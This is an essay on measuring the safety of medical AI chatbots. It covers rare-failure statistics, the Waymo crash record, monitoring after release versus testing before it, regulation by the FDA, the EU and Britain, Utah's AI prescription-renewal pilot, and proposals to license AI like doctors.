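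Advice about headaches is a much worse candidate for skipping explicit evaluation. Glasziou and colleagues rank conditions by how predictable they are without treatment, with a stuck bead at the predictable end and migraine and stroke near the other. If someone with a headache follows a chatbot's advice to lie down and feels better in the morning, they would probably have felt better anyway. Even a million such recoveries would not show that the advice was good. A model could meet the tenfold criterion in vignettes by cutting wrong choices of disposition from 55% to 5%, an elevenfold improvement, but that is a proxy, and the corresponding effect on health would be far harder to see.

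### Rare harms are expensive to rule out

A treatment can pass this kind of test and still fail in many patients. *A novel trial methodology to test interventions with very large effect sizes* discusses dostarlimab, a drug for one type of rectal cancer. Doctors found no sign of the tumour in any of the first 12 patients after treatment. That is overwhelming evidence that the drug has an effect, because such tumours don't normally vanish. But a drug that failed in one patient in five would have about a 7% chance of producing 12 successes in a row.

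The general calculation is simple. If a model fails in a share $r$ of cases, the chance that it gets through $n$ independent cases without a failure is $(1-r)^n$. After $n$ clean cases, a tester can rule out, with 95% confidence, any failure rate that would have made such a run less than 5% likely. The borderline rate satisfies

$$(1-r)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ln(1-r) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$$

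For small $r$, $\ln(1-r)$ is about $-r$, so

$$r \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. It is why the true rate of safety stops in the Boston study could still have been about 3%, even though none occurred in 100 conversations.

The more people use a model, the lower its failure rate needs to be. The last column of this table is based on the assumption that each of ChatGPT's 40 million daily health users asks one question.

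| Failure rate to rule out | Clean cases needed | Failures a day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 400,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 40,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 400 |

Most health questions are not emergencies, so few of those failures would be disasters. Still, at a rate of one dangerous mistake per 100,000 consultations, a doctor might never make one in a whole career, while a chatbot could make hundreds a day.

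The numbers of cases in the table are also minimums, because they assume the model doesn't fail during the test. A model that fails once in 2,000 cases is twice as good as a standard of 1 in 1,000 requires, but it has only a 22% chance of getting through 3,000 cases without a failure. If it fails once during the test, the tester needs about 4,700 cases in total to support the same claim. Estimating the failure rate to within 20% takes even more cases, because the tester has to observe about 96 failures, however good the model is. That means about 96,000 cases for a model that fails once in 1,000, and about 9.6 million for one that fails once in 100,000.

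The amount of testing needed depends on the error rate the model has to beat. If nurses on a telephone line missed 1 emergency in 100, then 300 emergencies without a miss would be enough to show that the model was no worse. This supports the optimists, because a very good model can quickly show that it meets a low standard. But once the model has replaced the nurses, the next version has to be compared with that model, which misses fewer emergencies, so the trial needs more cases (the lower rows of the first table).

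### What three hundred thousand clean cases would prove

The rule of three applies only if each case is an independent sample of real use and somebody knows whether the model handled it correctly. Meeting these conditions is harder than finding 300,000 cases. ChatGPT's health users supply that many in about 11 minutes, and a developer could generate as many vignettes without recruiting anyone.

Mount Sinai's extra tests of ChatGPT Health illustrate the first assumption. If the 128 correct answers came from independent cases, the failure rate would be below about 2.3%. But the tests covered only four illnesses, and correct answers on four randomly chosen illnesses are compatible with failure on as many as 53% of all illnesses (calculated with the exact formula, because the rule of three is too rough for a sample of four). Running the four vignettes another 300,000 times would not have shown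 that the chatbot usually under-triaged asthma.

The same problem arises when real users differ from the test cases. Let $q$ be the share of real conversations that are unlike anything in the test, perhaps because the patient leaves out the decisive symptom. Then

$$r_{\text{use}} = (1-q)\,r_{\text{test}} + q\,r_{\text{other}}$$

where $r_{\text{other}}$ is the failure rate in those conversations. More test cases narrow the uncertainty about $r_{\text{test}}$ but do nothing for the second term. Suppose that 1 conversation in 1,000 is of this kind and the model fails in half of them. The second term alone is then 1 in 2,000, which is 50 times the rate that 300,000 clean cases seemed to guarantee.

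This hardly matters for a mediocre model. If a model fails in 5% of test cases, the extra conversations raise the failure rate to about 5.05%. But if a model seems to fail once in 100,000 cases, those same conversations account for almost all of the risk. The assumption that test cases resemble real use therefore matters more as a model improves, contrary to the objection to explicit frameworks.

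A more capable model will probably also do better in the unusual conversations, which would lower $r_{\text{other}}$ too. But a test that leaves those conversations out can't measure the improvement, and someone has to suspect what is missing before they can collect examples of it. To support a claim of 1 in 100,000, a developer has to know either that such conversations are about that rare or that the model handles them well. A written list of the test's assumptions would at least give the developer a place to start looking for what the test leaves out.

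The system also has to stay the same during testing. Derek Jones's post *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025), on a system-safety mailing list, quotes Lorenzo Strigini's point that inferences from a clean record assume no change in the system or in how people use it. A developer that releases a new version every few months has to build a new record with each release, unless it can show that the old version's record applies to the new one.

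### The record of self-driving cars

Developers of self-driving cars faced this problem before developers of chatbots did. In 2013, American road crashes killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated that self-driving cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate was no higher. This is the rule of three applied to miles instead of cases. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to drive that far. By 2016, Google's 55 test cars had driven only 1.3 million miles.

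Those 275 million miles would be enough only if the cars caused no deaths. If they caused 20% fewer deaths than human drivers, the same fleet would have to drive 11 billion miles, which would take about 500 years, to have an 80% chance of demonstrating the improvement. Kalra and Paddock observed that better cars are harder to assess because they fail so rarely. They concluded that developers could not simply "drive their way to safety" and would also need simulations, tests of particular scenarios and pilot studies, though some uncertainty would remain.

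Ten years later, Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, has nearly covered the distance. Its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. According to the *Waymo Safety Impact* page, they had 95% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities. The published figures imply about three such crashes, compared with 58 for human drivers.

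This took millions of miles rather than billions because the improvement is far larger than 20% and serious injuries are more common than deaths. Human drivers in Waymo's comparison have 0.21 serious-injury crashes per million miles, so about 14 million miles without one would have been enough to show that the cars were no worse. At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would have been involved in only about three deaths over Waymo's whole distance, so even a record of no deaths would barely support the claim that the cars cause no more deaths than people do.

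The size of the benefit also depends on assumptions about human drivers. Police never hear about many minor crashes, so Waymo adjusts the human crash rate using an estimate that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. With that adjustment, Waymo's cars have 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Without it, the reduction would be about 74%, so the conclusion doesn't depend on the adjustment. The choice of comparison city matters more. Human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles on the San Francisco streets that Waymo uses, but 1.95 in Phoenix. Waymo's San Francisco cars have 90% fewer injury crashes than human drivers on the same streets, but would have 66% fewer if compared with Phoenix drivers.

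Anyone can make these checks because Waymo publishes its definitions and adjustments. It also designs its comparisons to comply with the RAVE checklist, a set of best practices for studies of self-driving safety that is on its way to becoming an international standard. The checklist closely resembles the forms that Raman and colleagues propose. Waymo's very good safety record made a written account of the comparison more useful, because people wanted to know whether to believe the record.

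Independent researchers also found a large benefit, though a smaller one. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers over roughly 50 million miles. Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) treats Austin as an exception, although Waymo's figures for that city show 84% fewer crashes with injuries. Quartz (2026) notes that the cars drive only on urban roads Waymo has already mapped. A health service would have similar reasons to check whether a chatbot's overall record applied to its own patients.

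A chatbot's developer would have more difficulty building a record like Waymo's. A car's sensors detect a collision, and federal rules require Waymo to report it, whereas a chatbot's developer seldom learns what happened to the patient. Forty million conversations a day could therefore provide less evidence about safety than a few thousand that were each followed by a phone call to the patient a week later.

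Waymo also built up its record while carrying passengers, so no one could have used it to decide in advance whether to let the cars on the road. Waymo describes the data as retrospective and uses separate methods to judge whether its cars are ready.

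## Whether monitoring after release can replace testing before it

Some developers of medical AI want to build up a safety record through use with patients, as Waymo did with passengers. They argue that models change faster than trials can produce results, so a developer should release a good model, monitor it and correct whatever goes wrong.

Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get medical software through US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) review, makes the case for monitoring in *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026). It calls a study before release a snapshot of one model version, which a company has to pay for before it has earned anything. Monitoring continues after launch and can catch failures that nobody thought to test for. Innolitics sells this kind of work, but its argument is reasonable.

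### How much of the delay is testing

The dates of two studies seem to support the complaint. The Oxford researchers collected their data between August and October 2024 and published in February 2026. By then, the developers of all three models had released newer ones. The Kenyan trial of AI Consult stopped enrolling patients in July 2025 and reported in June 2026, and the tool it tested was built on a model from 2024.

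But testing took little of that time. The Oxford trial collected its data in at most three months, and at least 15 more months passed before publication. The Kenyan researchers phoned their last patients about two weeks after enrolment ended, then took most of a year to report. A health service that ran such a trial for its own use could act on the results within weeks. Three months is still long for a developer that releases a new model every few months, but it is much less than the year and a half people usually complain about.

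### What watching can and cannot catch

Monitoring works well for errors that are frequent, visible and quickly discovered. One of the Oxford models gave a participant in Britain the Australian emergency number. If an update made a chatbot give that number to every British user, the developer would probably hear about it the same day.

Monitoring also provides messages from real patients, which vignettes lack. According to Innolitics, the FDA is considering three methods: rerunning the original benchmarks at intervals, having independent clinicians review a sample of real conversations, and checking whether a device's performance drifts over time. These are good ways to check task assumptions, but none of them shows what happened to the patient afterwards. Complaints from patients also miss cases where the patient died, for example from a haemorrhage.

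Missing reports also make monitoring slow. Suppose a chatbot is asked about 100,000 headaches a month, 100 of them caused by haemorrhages, and misses 10 of the haemorrhages. If one family in five reports a miss, the developer gets two reports a month. If an update then doubles the misses to 20, the developer gets four. By the usual statistical conventions, it would need about five months of reports to detect the change reliably. By then the update would have missed 50 more haemorrhages than the old version would have. The developer might well have replaced the update by then too, so rapid change makes monitoring difficult, as it does trials.

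If the developer learned the outcome of every case, it would see 10 misses a month before the update and 20 after it, and one month would be enough to detect the increase.

Even complete follow-up lacks a comparison group. In the Kenyan trial, treatment failed for 2.2% of the patients whose clinical officer had the tool. Someone monitoring only those patients could not have known whether that rate was good or bad. Slow harms are even harder to detect. A patient whose tablets no longer control their blood pressure may feel well for years, then have a stroke long after the model that renewed the prescription was retired.

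### Between a trial and a release

A developer can run the model silently as an alternative to a long trial or an open release. The model receives real patients' information and makes recommendations, which researchers record and hide from the people providing care. The FDA calls this shadow deployment, and McKinney and colleagues place it between tests on past data and randomised comparisons with routine care. A hospital could run a new version this way beside the old one for a few weeks before switching.

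Silent running can't harm a patient because no one sees the model's advice, but this also means it can't show whether anyone would follow that advice. The model also can't ask its own questions, so if a nurse interviews the student by phone, it receives only the answers to the nurse's questions.

Another option is to release the tool to clinics in stages, in random order. Clinics still waiting for it serve as the comparison group, and every clinic gets it in the end. Randomising individual patients needs fewer clinics, but Wang and Baiocchi show that it can give misleading results. Clinicians who have used the tool for one patient may carry habits learned from it into the care of patients who are supposed to be treated without it. In their analysis, this biases the result whether clinicians come to rely on the tool more or less. They recommend randomising clinicians instead, and recording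 what the tool would have advised whenever it is switched off, without showing the clinician.

Neither testing before release nor monitoring after it settles what to do when the model changes partway through. McKinney and colleagues suggest locking the version. This gives a clear answer, but the model it applies to may soon be obsolete.

Researchers could instead test the service as a whole by randomly assigning some clinics to receive whatever version is current. This would answer the question a health service actually faces, which is whether to subscribe. However, the average result could hide a bad version. If two versions each prevent five treatment failures per 1,000 patients and a third causes four, the average across equal numbers of patients on each version would be two failures prevented per 1,000. To find the bad version, researchers would have to record which version each patient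 encountered and, at every update, randomly assign some clinics to keep the old one for a while.

### What the FDA requires

American law ties the need for evidence mainly to what a product is for. In 2016, Congress exempted some software that advises clinicians from the definition of a medical device. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) quotes one condition, that clinicians can independently review the basis for a recommendation so that they don't rely primarily on it. The FDA's current guidance on the exemption, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), states that the agency's existing policies still apply to any software that meets the definition of a device, including software for patients and caregivers.

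A tool that shows a doctor its reasons might therefore need no FDA review, but a product meant to tell the student whether to call an ambulance could not use this exemption. The exemption does not depend on how capable the model is. A very capable model might even qualify less clearly, because clinicians who nearly always find it right may stop reviewing its reasons.

For software that does count as a device, the FDA already has a procedure for handling rapid change. In a *predetermined change control plan*, the maker states what it intends to change, how it will test each change and what result each change must achieve. Once the agency accepts the plan, the maker can release those updates without a new application. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) dates the earliest of these plans to 2020, years before Congress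 authorised them. Innolitics compares the plans to a programming practice in which engineers write the tests before the code, except that here "you're getting your tests pre-approved".

In September 2025, the FDA also asked for public advice on better ways to measure how devices perform in use, according to Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input on Real-World Performance of AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025). Medical Device Network (2025) reported the agency's observation that makers test many AI devices on past data or fixed benchmarks, and that such tests are not designed to predict behaviour in changing, real-world conditions.

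In an August 2026 discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, the FDA proposed grading the risk of each function on two scales, one for how independently it acts and one for how bad a wrong answer would be. Suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy ranks low, while advising someone with chest pain on whether to go to hospital ranks high, even though the device only provides information. Adding "talk to your doctor" doesn't lower the rank, and a function for patients may rank higher because patients can't check the answer. The FDA would also count sending everyone to the emergency department as harm.

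The amount of evidence would depend on the two grades. The maker would start with benchmarks covering up to ten areas, including whether the device asks good follow-up questions and recognises emergencies. It would then confirm the results in more realistic conditions, using one or more of five methods. These range from using past patients' records to running a prospective study, which not every device would need. The maker would have to test the finished product, not just the model inside it.

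Innolitics most welcomes a sentence on page 19 in which the FDA considers whether to "accept greater premarket uncertainty" in return for more monitoring. This is the closest any of these authorities comes to arguing that monitoring after release can replace testing before it. But the trade would apply to weak models as much as strong ones, and the FDA might be unable to enforce the monitoring. FDA Law Blog's *Regulating a Moving Target* notes that the monitoring ideas may require new legal powers, whereas the proposals for testing before release appear to fit within existing processes. If the agency relaxed the tests before it could enforce monitoring, it could end up with less evidence both before and after release.

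None of this is policy yet. The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the page that introduces the paper, states that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and sets no expectations for evidence. RAPS's *GenAI* reports more than 500 comments with widely differing advice. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) shows that the two scales, which grade by use and consequence, have some support in industry too.

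### Europe and Britain

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, treats an AI system as high-risk if it is a medical device that needs approval from an outside body, or a safety component of one. The maker must assess the system before selling it and monitor it afterwards. Changes to a learning system don't trigger a new assessment if the maker set them out in advance, much as under the FDA's change plans. The Act originally applied these duties to medical devices from August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay to August 2028 at the latest. On either timetable, the duties do not yet bind device makers in December 2026, although the EU's older device law already requires clinical evidence.

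Elsewhere in the Act, greater capability adds duties. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations has capabilities that could pose a systemic risk, so its developer must carry out further evaluations and report serious incidents.

In Britain, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency also regulates software according to its intended purpose and risk. Rules in force since June 2025 require makers to monitor their devices more closely in use. They add to the existing duty to show that a device is safe and performs as intended before it goes on sale.

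### Nine months of renewals in Utah

Utah has gone further towards releasing first. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) describes how supervision loosens in the state's pilot with Doctronic, whose AI renews prescriptions for $4. In each group of medicines, the company's physicians check the first 250 requests before the prescriptions go out and the next 1,000 afterwards. After that, the system works alone and refers a case to a clinician only when its own rules require it.

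Here a duty does end as a system builds up a record of reviewed renewals, but a high benchmark score doesn't reduce the number of reviews required. That number is also fairly small. Even if the first 250 reviews found no serious error, the true rate of serious errors could still be a little over 1%.

Patients made 2,317 renewal requests from January to September 2026, and the AI completed fewer than 600. Doctronic reports no adverse events and 97% agreement with doctors, compared with the 99% it claimed at launch, according to Deseret News (2026). The state has recruited ten volunteer clinicians to check the AI's decisions. In 13 of the renewals they reviewed, both physicians disagreed with the AI and the case raised a safety concern. If they reviewed only renewals the AI had completed, those 13 cases are more than 2% of all the renewals it completed.

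Monitoring has therefore already found something the company's own figures did not show, but it can find only what is in the file. Levothyroxine, a thyroid drug on the list, requires blood tests for safe use. Researchers writing in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, quoted in Nonalgorithmic, found nothing in the public documents to show that the system has access to such results. They write, "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see." A physician who later reviews the same file can't see the results either.

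The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considered whether the pilot should require access to patients' health records, and compared the benefits of access with the information doctors ordinarily have when they renew a prescription. The comparison is fair because a busy doctor may also renew without looking much up. To learn whether the pilot is safer than ordinary renewal, the state would need to follow similar patients who renewed through a doctor.

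Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, accepts in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* (Bressman, 2026) that refills are less risky than diagnosis. But he describes a pattern in which companies set their own benchmarks, persuade regulators that these are adequate, and promise to study performance later. He wants the risks "measured before deployment, not discovered after harm occurs". This is slightly unfair to Utah, because physicians did check the first renewals before patients received anything. His point about who sets the standard is stronger. The Associated Press reported in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) that five AI specialists oversee the programme and that none of them is a doctor.

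The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy replies that the agreement is not an endorsement, and that 12 months of controlled testing will give the state data before it makes policy. By October, before those 12 months were over, the state also had pilots with Legion, Nolla and August AI (Bruce, 2026, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*).

### More capable models get riskier jobs

People give better models more to do, as Doctronic's progress from supervised to unsupervised work illustrates. This is a general problem for anyone who hopes that capability will make testing unnecessary.

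*Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2025) divides medical uses into four levels of autonomy and argues that the evidence for each use should match its level.

| Level | What the system may do | Example | Main difficulties |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | Explain, without personal advice | What is an MRI? | Made-up facts, bias |
| L1 | Extract and combine information | List the drugs in this discharge note | Tracing claims to sources, privacy |
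| L2 | Recommend, without acting | Is an MRI appropriate for this patient? | Consistent reasoning, fairness |
| L3 | Plan and act under supervision | Gather results, draft an order, queue it for sign-off | Use of tools, working with people |

Each level of the scale has the unsolved problems of the levels below it, plus its own. The scale ends at supervised agents, so it does not cover Doctronic's final phase.

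The pressure to give AI more autonomy is partly economic. Alon Bergman, a health economist at the University of Pennsylvania, told Penn LDI that using AI to help existing clinicians can't make up for a shortage of tens of thousands of physicians, because the number of clinicians still limits how many patients they can see. Only systems that work with little or no supervision add capacity. He thinks these systems are becoming good enough, because recent trials show they do well at much of the thinking primary care requires.

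Moving up a level can cancel out an improvement in accuracy. Suppose a model is wrong in 4% of cases and a physician catches four in five of its errors, so patients receive wrong decisions in 0.8% of cases. If its successor is wrong in only 1% of cases but works alone, patients receive wrong decisions in 1% of cases, slightly more than before.

The consequences of each error can also grow. In the FDA's examples, a system that independently prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat ranks below one that independently starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke. That treatment can save a patient with a blocked artery, but it could kill the student if the system mistook his bleed for a clot. If a chatbot only told him to lie down, he could still change his mind.

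### Licensing AI like a doctor

The device rules suit software with one narrow task, such as spotting a lesion on a scan. A general model can interpret laboratory results, suggest doses and answer patients' questions. Nobody can test it on every case it might meet, just as nobody tests doctors on every case. In *Software as a Medical Practitioner*, Bressman, Shachar and Stern (2025) therefore ask whether it is time to license AI. Under their proposal, as Penn LDI describes it, a model would pass exams, work under supervision in accredited health systems, and receive permission for particular tasks with a stated degree of autonomy. It would take updated tests every year, and a board could suspend it.

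Bergman published a similar plan in April 2026 with Wachter and Emanuel, although those two disagree about whether doctors should stay in charge. Under their plan, an AI model would need to score at least the human median on all three parts of the US medical licensing exam, then complete a supervised period in a clinic with human review. A licence would cover a defined job in that setting for a year or two. The FDA's August paper borrows from these ideas, and Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026) describes the FDA's approach as similar to how doctors are evaluated.

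Licensing suits capable systems better in one respect, because it is based on a range of skills instead of a single function. But it doesn't reduce evaluation, because a licensed model would still need an exam, a supervised trial and regular retesting. Its licence would also state the settings and uses for which the results are supposed to hold. Raman and colleagues ask for much of this on their cards.

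The proposals also disagree about the value of a medical exam. Bressman writes that "passing a board-style exam is no longer a meaningful benchmark", while Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel make one the entrance requirement. Bressman seems right, given how little exam scores predicted in the Oxford trial. Medical exams work for people partly because examiners can assume skills they don't test, such as that a graduate who can describe an asthma attack will also recognise a severe one. That assumption is unsafe for models, since ChatGPT Health triaged every stroke correctly but usually under-triaged asthma. The supervised period would be a much better test.

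Critics raise legal problems too. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports doubts about the FDA's authority over devices that can do a doctor's work, and concern about confusion between regulators, since states license doctors. Responsibility for mistakes is also harder to assign. A doctor who renews the wrong drug is identifiable, licensed and insured. In Utah, as researchers point out in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, responsibility is spread across the developer, a physician who reviewed earlier requests, the state, the pharmacy and the patient who accepted the terms.

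How strict a licence is depends on who writes the rules. The Cicero Institute's *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), a model bill for states, offers three classes of licence and four levels of autonomy, and guarantees a decision within 90 days of a complete application. Its licensing board would need a two-thirds majority to restrict what AI may do, so if monitoring revealed a problem, a restriction could have majority support and still fail.

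Annual renewal also suits people better than software. A doctor changes little in a year, but a developer may change its model several times. A flaw in how a licensed model assesses headaches would also affect every clinic using it at once, whereas the same flaw in a doctor endangers only that doctor's patients.
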